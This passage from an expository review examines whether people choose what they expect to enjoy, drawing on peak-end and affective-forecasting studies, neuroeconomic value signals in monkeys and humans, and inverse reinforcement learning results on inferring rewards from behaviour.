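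These results are evidence against the claim that people always choose what will feel best. Kahneman and colleagues thought the results also answered the charge that utility theory is circular. Once researchers measure utility separately from choice, the statement that people maximise it "is not a tautology; it can be proved false".

### Peaks, endings and duration

In an earlier study, Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. Two of the lists appear below, with three ways of summarising them.

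| Ratings | Sum | Average of all ratings | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The second list adds five minutes of discomfort to the first, so its sum is higher, but people judged it much less unpleasant. Kahneman explained this by the *peak-end rule*, according to which people evaluate a past experience by averaging its most intense moment and its last one. The rule implies *duration neglect*, meaning that an experience's length has little effect on how people evaluate it afterwards.

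Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found both effects in a Toronto hospital. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The examinations lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour, but duration had almost no correlation (0.03) with patients' later ratings of the whole procedure. The average of their pain ratings at the worst and last moments had a correlation of 0.67 with those later ratings.

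In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tested whether a gentler ending would change what patients did. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the second group had less pain at the end and rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 in the first group.

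Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' previous colonoscopies, their reasons for having the examination and any abnormal findings. This is weak evidence that the ending affected patients' choices, although it did affect their memories. Most of the patients had taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory.

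Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than the special importance of peaks and endings. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results and found that duration had essentially no effect on people's evaluations. The peak-end average predicted those evaluations well, with a correlation of 0.58, but the average of all moments predicted them about as well. Someone who went by the average of all the ratings in the table above would also slightly prefer the longer episode.

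Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, looked for the effect in daily life, using 131,575 reports from 1,889 people. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being, but the size of the effect depended on the wording of the question. The effect may also fade with time, since *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (November 2026) reports that one study found it weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event.

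Duration neglect may partly reflect how people understand the question. In 2000 Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein argued that people asked to evaluate an experience think they should say how good or bad it was on average, just as someone might call a film good without considering its length. People paid more attention to duration when the researchers made this reading less likely. This explains some of the ratings, but not why students chose 90 seconds in cold water over 60.

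### Predicting future feelings

People also have to choose between things they have never tried, so they must predict how each would feel. Psychologists call this *affective forecasting*. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) described an *impact bias*, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. One cause is that people concentrate on the event and forget what else will be happening. For example, someone planning a beach holiday may picture the sunset without thinking about sunburn. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news.

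Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that researchers had exaggerated the bias by the way they asked their questions. In a typical study, people imagine that their candidate has won an election and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the election, the researchers ask how happy they are without mentioning the result. Levine and her colleagues found that most people took the first question to be about how they would feel when *thinking* about the result, so their predictions and later reports were about different things.

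When the researchers asked about feelings towards the election result both times, people predicted them accurately. Levine and her colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated their general feelings some time after an event by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large error. For feelings about the event itself, the average error was about zero immediately afterwards and 0.37 standard deviations after a delay. The 0.37 estimate comes from few studies and is too uncertain to show whether people were accurate. Wilson and Gilbert criticised the paper in 2013, and Levine, Lench and colleagues published a reply.

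Even if the bias is partly a misunderstanding, it could still affect real decisions. Someone who takes a job because they imagine being delighted with the salary may be right that they will be delighted whenever they think about it, but they will spend most of their working life thinking about other things.

Forecasting errors also don't always lead to worse choices. If Anna overestimates her enjoyment of both the visit and the concert by 10 points, she will still rank them correctly. She will choose the less pleasant evening only if her two errors differ enough to reverse their order.

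The best recent evidence suggests that people predict their everyday feelings fairly well. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 Australian adults to predict each evening how they would feel the next day, and up to nine times a day asked how they felt. On a 100-point scale, people overestimated their pleasant feelings by about 3 points and their unpleasant ones by about 6. They did worse when predicting a whole week, overestimating unpleasant feelings by 16 points. But they could tell which days would be better than usual. When someone predicted 10 points more pleasant feeling than usual for the next day, they felt on average 2.6 points better than usual.

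Each morning in a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to. They expected it to make them feel slightly worse than it did, but their forecasts again tracked which events would be more unpleasant. Moeck and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between two events, so they could not check whether people would have picked the better one.

### Expecting to be happier with one option and choosing another

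A hedonist can accept all of these mistakes, since on the hedonic account people choose what they *think* will be most pleasant. Most students in the cold-water experiment said the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. This supports the hedonist's reply, although the students gave these ratings after choosing and may have been justifying their choices.

A more direct test is to ask people which option they think would make them happier and which they would choose. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones did this with about 2,700 Americans in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). One question described two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only six hours of sleep.

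In 83% of answers across all the scenarios, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, so expected happiness was a very good guide to choice. Careless answers could explain some of the mismatches, but carelessness should produce errors in both directions about equally often, and people chose the better-paid job more often than they expected it to make them happier.

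The economists then looked for other things that predicted choice among people with the same expectations about happiness. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family all helped predict their choices. For instance, Anna might take the second job to support her parents even though she expects to be less happy in it.

These choices were hypothetical, but the same economists later studied a real one. In 2014 they published a survey of 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes, which help determine where they would train for the next few years. The students also ranked the programmes by how happy they expected to be in them. The two rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between a programme's prestige and its other attractions.

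Hedonists could object that "happiness" in a survey may mean more than a balance of pleasure over pain. Benjamin and his colleagues tried several descriptions of well-being, but some mismatches remained with each. A better reply for the hedonist is that someone may choose the prestigious programme because the thought of it pleases them now, even though they expect to be happier elsewhere.

To test this, researchers would need people to rate how pleasant each option is to imagine before choosing one, much as Cabanac did for everyday decisions. They would also need to change how pleasant an option is to imagine without changing people's beliefs about it, to rule out Sidgwick's explanation that the desire comes first.

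### Choosing shocks

Timothy Wilson, who helped develop research on affective forecasting, also gave people a choice between discomfort and having nothing to do. In *Just think* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues first let participants try several stimuli, including a mild electric shock, and asked whether they would pay to avoid another shock. Each participant then sat alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could also press a button to shock themselves.

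Among those who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once. Most who did pressed the button only a few times, but one man pressed it 190 times.

The obvious hedonic explanation is that being bored was worse than being shocked. When the participants said they would pay to avoid a shock, they weren't comparing it with 15 minutes of boredom. To avoid circularity, though, the hedonist needs to measure how unpleasant each person finds the waiting and the shock before anyone knows who will press the button. If the explanation is right, people who are more bored, or who mind the shock less, should press the button more.

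In 2016 Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues came closer to such a test by varying boredom. They had 69 people watch a monotonous, sad or neutral film for an hour with a shock button within reach. People gave themselves more and stronger shocks during the monotonous film than during either of the others. The result supports the boredom explanation, but hedonists still have to explain why sadness, which is also unpleasant, didn't have the same effect. Perhaps a shock relieves boredom but not sadness, or perhaps bored people want something to happen whether or not it makes them feel better.

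Curiosity is another possible motive. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left people with prank pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them. In another experiment, people were less likely to look at unpleasant pictures if they had first been asked to predict how they would feel afterwards. This is a problem for the view that people always choose by anticipated pleasure, because if they were already making such predictions, asking for one should have changed little. A hedonist can say that unsatisfied curiosity is itself unpleasant. Researchers could test this by checking whether people's discomfort beforehand predicts who clicks.

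### Effort, fear and spicy food

People normally avoid unnecessary effort, yet they run marathons and do crosswords. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola reviewed this puzzle in *The Effort Paradox* (2018). In one experiment, Michael Norton and colleagues had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box already assembled. The builders offered 78 cents on average to keep theirs, and the others offered 48 cents.

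The bids measure decision utility, so they can't also serve as evidence of pleasure. A hedonist would say that the builders bid more because they were proud of their boxes. This may be right, but to test it, researchers would need to ask people how proud they felt and check whether pride explains the higher bids.

There is good evidence that mental effort usually feels bad while it lasts. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (2024), Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld combined 170 studies and found that people reported more frustration, stress and other unpleasant feelings when a task required more effort. So people who choose a hard puzzle for pleasure must usually be looking forward to solving it, unless they are among those who enjoy the struggle. Asking them to rate their feelings during and after the puzzle could show which. In most of these studies, however, researchers set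 the tasks, and people may feel differently about effort they have chosen.

People can also learn to choose effort. In 2022 Georgia Clay and colleagues rewarded one group for how much effort they put into a mental task, while a second group's rewards didn't depend on effort. When both groups later did arithmetic with no reward, the first group chose harder problems. Troland could have explained this by their past rewards, without assuming that anyone expected to enjoy the arithmetic.

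The hedonic account is better at explaining why people choose frightening or painful entertainment, because many say they enjoy it. Paul Rozin and colleagues (2013) listed 29 activities that are unpleasant at first, such as eating very hot chillies and listening to sad music, and found that many people enjoyed each one. Rozin called this *benign masochism* and suggested that people enjoy knowing they are safe while their bodies react as if they were in danger.

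Marc Andersen and colleagues (2020) sent 110 visitors through a haunted house with heart-rate monitors. Visitors enjoyed it most when they were moderately frightened, and less when they were terrified or hardly frightened at all. A hedonist could predict from this pattern that visitors given a second ticket would prefer a route that frightens them moderately to a tamer or more terrifying one. If many people instead chose a route they expected to enjoy less, pleasure in the visit would not explain their choice.

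## The search for one value scale in the brain, from 1999

Gul and Pesendorfer held that Anna's utility function only summarises her choices. Other researchers hoped to find utility in her brain. If certain nerve cells, or *neurons*, fire faster the more an option is worth to her, utility is a physical quantity that scientists can measure before she chooses. The field of *neuroeconomics* grew out of this idea.

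In *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex* (1999), Platt and Glimcher recorded neurons in an area of the monkey brain that helps turn what the animal sees into eye movements. Many physiologists still modelled such areas on the reflex, in which a sensation triggers a movement. Platt and Glimcher thought the neurons might also represent the two quantities decision theory requires, the size of a reward and its probability.

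In the first experiment, a monkey looked at a central light while two other lights came on. The central light then changed colour to show which of the two the monkey had to look at to get juice. The researchers varied how much juice each movement earned but kept the lights and movements the same. Of 40 neurons, 25 fired differently depending on the amount. When the researchers instead varied how often each movement was correct, 15 of 20 neurons responded to the change.

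The researchers then let monkeys choose freely between the two lights. The monkeys looked more often at the light that brought more juice. The researchers estimated the value of each movement from the juice it had earned over the previous ten trials, and the activity of 56% of 36 neurons varied with this estimate.

These neurons tracked the value of an eye movement mostly early in the trial. Closer to the movement, their firing depended more on where the monkey was about to look. The experiment also used only one kind of reward at a time. A monkey can compare two amounts of the same juice by volume, so it doesn't need a common scale for different rewards.

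### An exchange rate between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between different juices in varying amounts. They recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes.

The monkey's choices give an exchange rate between the juices. Suppose it nearly always takes one drop of grape juice over one or two drops of apple juice, but nearly always takes four drops of apple over one of grape. When offered three drops of apple or one of grape, it picks each half the time, so one drop of grape is worth three of apple. If value rises in proportion to amount, two drops of grape are worth six of apple.

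Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and some tracked only which juice it chose. The table shows what each type would register in the invented example, with values in drops of apple juice.

| Offer | Monkey takes | Value of the apple juice offered | Value of the juice chosen | Juice chosen |
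|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | Apple | 5 | 5 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 3 | 6 | Grape |

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report that these three quantities explained the recordings better than many alternatives, including the total value of both offers and the difference between them. The neurons that followed chosen value are the best evidence for a common currency. Such a neuron should fire about equally when the monkey takes one drop of grape juice and when it takes three of apple, although the two differ in taste and volume. Whether a juice appeared on the left or the right also made no difference, so these neurons followed the value of goods rather than movements.

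Padoa-Schioppa and Assad inferred the exchange rate from choices, as an economist would. The firing of the neurons was separate evidence, because it could have turned out to track volume or sweetness rather than value.

Later experiments found that orbitofrontal neurons also responded to how long a monkey would have to wait for juice and how much effort it would take to get it. Karli Watson and Michael Platt found that male macaques would give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and that the activity of orbitofrontal neurons varied with the combined value of the juice and the picture.

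The value these neurons signalled for apple juice did not depend on which juice was the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that this could explain why choices are rarely circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), since fixed values put all the options in a single order.

However, the firing rates depend on the range of values on offer. If a neuron's rate runs from 0 to 20 spikes a second, 10 spikes a second may stand for 2.5 units of value in a session where the best offer is worth 5, but for 5 units where the best offer is worth 10. Neurons seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adjust fully to a new range. This adjustment helps the same neurons handle choices between ice creams and choices between cars, but it also means that nobody can tell how much an option is worth from a firing rate without knowing the range.

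### Food, money and mugs

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen caused by the activity of many thousands of neurons at once.

Many of these studies measure value with an auction designed to make people bid honestly. Anna states the most she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at that price. If the mug is worth £3 to her, her best bid is £3. If she bids £2 and the price is £2.50, she misses a bargain, and if she bids £4 and the price is £3.50, she overpays.

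In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. According to the abstract, quoted in *Where our brain computes value* (Bownds, 2009), activity in one area followed the value of all three. That area was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the front of the brain and overlaps with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

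FitzGerald, Seymour and Dolan (2009), in *The Role of Human Orbitofrontal Cortex in Value Comparison for Incommensurable Objects*, asked 16 people to choose between cash and bundles of mugs, USB keys, chocolates or biscuits. They took a bundle's value to be the sum of money at which a person was equally likely to choose either. They also measured how quickly people's choices changed on either side of that point. If a bundle is worth *v* to someone, the chance that they take a sum of money *m* instead is roughly

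*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *v*)/*s*)),

where a larger *s* means less consistent choices. If *v* is £10 and *s* is £2, the person takes £10 half the time, £13 about 82% of the time and £16 about 95% of the time. The formula therefore uses the size of the gap between the values, as well as their order.

Activity in the inner orbitofrontal cortex followed the size of this gap. FitzGerald and colleagues called the goods incommensurable, but not in Raz and Williams's sense, since people could put a money value on each bundle. People also valued several items together at less than the sum of their separate values. Value therefore doesn't always rise in proportion to amount, as it would have to for the simple exchange rate between juices to hold.

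Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher asked more directly whether food and money share a scale. They found that activity in the hypothalamus followed only the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex followed only the value of money. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed both values when the researchers expressed them in the same unit. Levy and Glimcher suggested that the brain values each kind of reward separately before putting them on one scale. Shizgal and Conover had proposed a similar sequence for sugar and brain stimulation in rats.

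### Overlap and shared patterns

Activity in a brain area can rise with the value of both food and money even if different neurons respond to each. fMRI divides the brain into small cubes called *voxels*, each containing many neurons. Suppose an area has two voxels. Highly valued food raises activity in the first by 4 units and leaves the second unchanged, while a large sum of money does the reverse. Average activity in the area rises by 2 in both cases, which looks like a common scale even though food and money affect different voxels.

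A stronger test is to train a computer program to recognise the pattern of activity for valuable food, then check whether it can recognise valuable money. The program would fail in the two-voxel example, because it would rely on activity in the first voxel.

In 2013, Daniel McNamee and colleagues scanned 13 people as they bid up to €4 for food, money and small consumer goods. They then trained a program to tell high from low value using brain activity, after removing the overall rise in activity so that the program had to rely on finer patterns. In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a program trained on any one category could tell high from low value in either of the others. Lower down, they found patterns for food and for consumer goods that did not transfer to other categories.

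This is better evidence for a shared scale than overlap alone, but the program only sorted items into high and low value. It could succeed even if a €3 snack and a €3 trinket produced signals of different strengths. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's monkey recordings come closer to showing an exchange rate, though only for juices. It is also unclear how well the human and monkey evidence fit together. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that human studies often find value signals nearer the middle of the brain, in a region with few connections to the one recorded in monkeys.

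### Losses, shocks and salience

Anna would need pleasure and pain on a common scale to weigh a concert against a headache. Most early experiments used only rewards. To include losses, FitzGerald and colleagues gave people £25 and six objects and asked which they would rather give up. Orbitofrontal activity again followed the gap in value between the options. In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, people could win or lose money, or receive apple juice or an unpleasant salty taste. Ventromedial activity followed the expected value of both money and tastes, in partly overlapping areas.

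Experiments that use only rewards also can't separate value from *salience* (how important or attention-grabbing something is). A prize of $100 is better than a prize of $1, but it is also more exciting. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, separated the two by adding punishments. People rated how pleasant or unpleasant each cue was, from 1 to 9, and the researchers calculated salience by squaring each rating's distance from the neutral point of 5.

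| Pleasantness rating | Value | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 5)² = 16 |
| 3 | 3 | (3 − 5)² = 4 |
| 5 | 5 | (5 − 5)² = 0 |
| 7 | 7 | (7 − 5)² = 4 |
| 9 | 9 | (9 − 5)² = 16 |

From 5 upwards, value and salience rise together. Across the full scale, value keeps rising while salience falls and then rises again.

The 18 participants saw shapes that signalled they might gain or lose money, see a picture of a pleasant face, or get an electric shock to the ankle. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value and had no clear relation to salience, although such a small study could miss a weak relation. Activity in the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, varied with both value and salience, while activity in the anterior insula varied with salience.

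After Zhang and colleagues controlled for value and salience, average activity in the value areas didn't depend on whether people expected money, a face or a shock, as we would expect if the brain used a single scale. Finer patterns of activity did differ with the kind of outcome people expected, so these areas contain information about more than value.

Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable found a similar division when they combined 206 fMRI studies in 2013. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value, for both money and rewards such as food. In other regions, including the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others. Salience could explain this, because activity that follows salience would fall as a punishment became milder and rise as a reward became larger, though value increases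 in both cases.

### Changing the signal

A neuron's activity could track value without affecting choice. To test whether it does affect choice, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues in 2020 stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys while the animals chose between juices.

A weak current excites all the neurons near the electrode, including those for each juice. The researchers predicted that its effects would bias choices rather than cancel out, because the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose in one session the grape offers are worth up to 3 units and the apple offers up to 6. If the current raises the firing of both groups by a tenth of their full range, it adds 0.3 units to the value of the grape juice and 0.6 to that of the apple juice. The monkey should then choose apple more often than usual.

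Over 96 sessions, the monkeys' choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges. The bias usually changed as predicted, so the current can't simply have made the monkeys prefer one juice.

When the researchers showed two offers in sequence and applied a stronger current during one, the monkeys tended to choose the other. Strong currents could also make their choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that even weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers.

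These experiments are the best evidence that a value signal helps produce choices, at least between juices. In WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), Padoa-Schioppa made the much broader claim that the same circuit underlies "all sorts of choices people make", including elections, and probably major decisions such as whom to marry. Experiments on two monkeys choosing between drinks can't establish this. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv later questioned whether such recordings show that the brain compares values at all.

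### Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

In a common test of the effects of brain damage, a monkey eats as much as it wants of one food, then chooses between that food and another. A healthy monkey usually switches to the other food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex switch much less. These monkeys have normal memory and can learn normally which object brings a reward, so the damage seems to specifically affect how they update or compare values.

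However, the same monkeys still have normal basic preferences between foods, which suggests that some choices don't need this region. Damage to the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, closer to where many human studies find value signals, didn't stop monkeys from switching. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that temporarily shutting down this inner part in rats didn't affect their choices either. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that shutting down an area further to the side severely disrupted mice's choices between juices.

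Nathalie Camille and colleagues studied how people with orbitofrontal damage chose between combinations of foods. Their preferences ran in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) more often than healthy people's. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. But the patients could have had stable values and made more mistakes in comparing them. If Anna values three meals at 5, 4.9 and 4.8, a few errors are enough to make her choices run in a circle.

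Stott and Redish (2015) raise a different problem in *Representations of Value in the Brain*: value signals appear in too many places. Researchers have found signals related to reward even in the part of the cortex that first processes vision. Some of these signals may direct attention or prepare movements. Others may belong to separate decision systems, which could rank Anna's evenings differently. The brain would then need a way to settle the conflict.

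Caleb Strait and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys and found that signals about the value of the chosen option appeared earlier in the ventral striatum than in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Of these two areas, only the striatum showed activity that predicted the choice in advance. In that task, the ventromedial signal may have reflected a decision already made elsewhere in the brain. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows where the brain first works out the value of each offer.

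### Choice value and felt pleasure

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad measured the decision utility of each juice, not how much the monkeys enjoyed it. Many of these studies call this quantity "subjective value". Economists use that term only for what someone chooses, as *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes, but it makes the studies easy to read as evidence about pleasure.

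Motoki, Sugiura and Kawashima (2019), in *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products*, compared books people buy for enjoyment with books they buy for their usefulness. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with how much the 27 participants would pay for either kind. This is only tentative evidence that the brain values usefulness and pleasure on one scale, because participants found the two sets of books similarly enjoyable, with average scores of 4.2 and 3.8 out of 7. Activity in the ventral striatum can also follow salience, and the study included nothing unpleasant that could help separate salience from value.

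Zhang and colleagues did ask about pleasure, and found that ventromedial activity followed people's ratings. A hedonist would expect this, but so would a critic, because people usually find the things they want pleasant. Ballesta's experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either, since the current could have made a juice seem more enjoyable or just made the monkey want it more.

To distinguish choice value from pleasure, researchers would need to scan people who choose an option they expect to enjoy less, such as the medical students who preferred a prestigious hospital to one where they expected to be happier. If ventromedial activity were higher for the option they chose, it would track choice value rather than expected happiness. If it were higher for the option they expected to enjoy more, it might reflect pleasure, but the choice would have been determined by something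 else.

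## What behaviour alone can show, from 2000

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used a monkey's choices to work out how much it valued each juice, then looked for neurons whose activity tracked that value. Computer scientists have studied how much anyone could learn from choices alone. Their results are mathematical, so they apply to people as well as machines.

The results come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. "Reward" here means only a number, such as 1 for winning a chess game, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each situation, a *reward function* gives the reward for each action, and a *policy* gives the probability of taking that action.

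*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and looks for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of Ng and Russell's aims was to model how people and animals learn.

### Many rewards for one policy

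Ng and Russell assumed that the policy they observed was the best one for some reward function, and found that many functions would fit, including one that is zero everywhere. If nothing Anna does earns any reward, every policy earns the same total, so whatever she does is optimal. A constant utility function fits every set of purchases for the same reason.

Their condition for a policy to be optimal makes this easy to check. Let *R* list the reward in each situation, and let *γ* be a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy, and *P*ₐ the same table if the person takes some other action *a* instead. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every such action,

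(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The part (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each situation onwards, so the condition means that no departure from the policy would lead to better prospects. If *R* is zero, the left side is zero and every policy passes.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also points out that someone whose reward is always zero may do anything, including exactly what a person with a definite goal would do. A method that always recognised people without goals would therefore sometimes conclude that people with goals had none.

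Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly favours the observed policy over other policies, and keeping the rewards small. These rules select a single reward function, but they are no evidence that Anna is pursuing it.

Behaviour may also not show when a reward comes. Suppose reaching her friend's bedside is worth 5 to Anna and nothing else matters. We could instead assign 2 to boarding the bus and 3 to reaching the bedside, and take back the 2 if she gives up and goes home. Going is still worth 5 in total, and turning back is worth nothing. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that changes of this kind never alter which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result. So a hedonist can't tell from Anna's journeys alone whether she gets her pleasure from setting out or from arriving.

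An inferred reward function can still be useful. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred one from the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a separate set of trips. But any other reward function that implied the same routes would have been just as accurate.

Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity if they already know how a person turns rewards into choices. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assumed that people choose better options more often, according to a known formula much like the one FitzGerald and colleagues used for cash and mugs. If that formula is right, researchers can determine a person's reward function up to a constant by observing their choices in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors.

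### Tea or coffee on five mornings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They used the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's skills, biases and habits. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and *π* the policy, then

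*p*(*R*) = *π*.

An observer sees only the policy *π*, which is not enough to determine the reward *R*, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 10 is not enough to determine the first number.

Suppose Anna drinks tea every morning from Monday to Friday, except on Wednesday, when she has coffee. The table gives four explanations.

| Explanation | Rewards on the other four days | Rewards on Wednesday | How she chooses | Her total |
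|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Takes the higher reward | 5 |
| Perfect minimiser | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea 0, coffee −1 | Takes the lower reward | −5 |
| No goal | Both 0 | Both 0 | Has a fixed habit of coffee on Wednesdays and tea otherwise | 0 |
| Tea lover who slips | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the higher reward, but picks up the wrong jar on Wednesday | 4 |

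All four fit the record perfectly, but they have different implications for what would be good for Anna. A friend who makes her drinks should serve what she usually takes if she is a maximiser, and the opposite if she is a minimiser.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy if we combine it with a suitable planner. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Watching Anna for longer wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

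### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The minimiser and the creature of habit seem like contrived explanations, and a scientist would normally prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

Any program that contains a planner and a reward function can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so a description of the policy need not be much longer than the simplest explanation of it. A short extra instruction then turns that description into any one of the first three explanations in the table. For the maximiser, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy picks and 0 to everything else, then pick the option with the highest reward. If the simplest explanation of Anna's policy takes 1,000 bits and the added steps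 take 20, each of the three explanations takes at most 1,020 bits, so a preference for simplicity will hardly count against them.

Behaviour alone also can't distinguish an explanation from one with the opposite goal. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, the behaviour stays the same. The two explanations are almost equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the explanation we would find most sensible is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible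 explanation was a single character. Their proofs therefore apply only to languages that can express the basic steps briefly.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Everyone we have met fits the description of a minimiser as well as Anna does, so we can't dismiss that description by saying that nobody is like that. Asking Anna which drink she prefers doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is more behaviour, and a perfect minimiser would say she preferred tea if saying so had the lowest reward.

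### A biased person or a different world

Even if we assume Anna is trying to get good drinks, her choices may not reveal how she perceives the drinks. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied people who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results, while an observer sees only their choices.

Suppose 60% of the cups at one café are good and 20% at another. Anna recognises every good cup but mistakes half of the bad ones for good. She will think 60 + (½ × 40) = 80% of the cups at the first café are good, and 20 + (½ × 80) = 60% at the second. An unbiased customer whose cafés really served 80% and 60% good cups would make the same choices with the same probabilities, provided the two customers started with the same beliefs and learned and chose in the same way. Biechy and colleagues proved that in such cases an observer can only guess which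 customer they are watching, no matter how long they watch.

An experimenter can sometimes detect bias by intervening. If a café secretly serves a long run of bad cups, an unbiased customer will go elsewhere, but a customer with strong *confirmation bias*, who discounts bad cups more the more she trusts the café, may keep coming back. The test can't detect bias in a customer who overlooks some good cups but never mistakes a bad one for good, because she judges a run of bad cups just as an unbiased customer would. Even when the test works, the experimenter has to assume a particular account of how people learn and choose.

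### What a single number can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. For any single policy, we can find a reward function that fits it. But several policies may satisfy the same goal, and it can then be impossible to reward all of them without also rewarding a policy that fails.

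Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved this for *Markov* rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current situation and action. One of their examples is the goal of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has two situations and two actions, and the goal is to take each action in exactly one situation.

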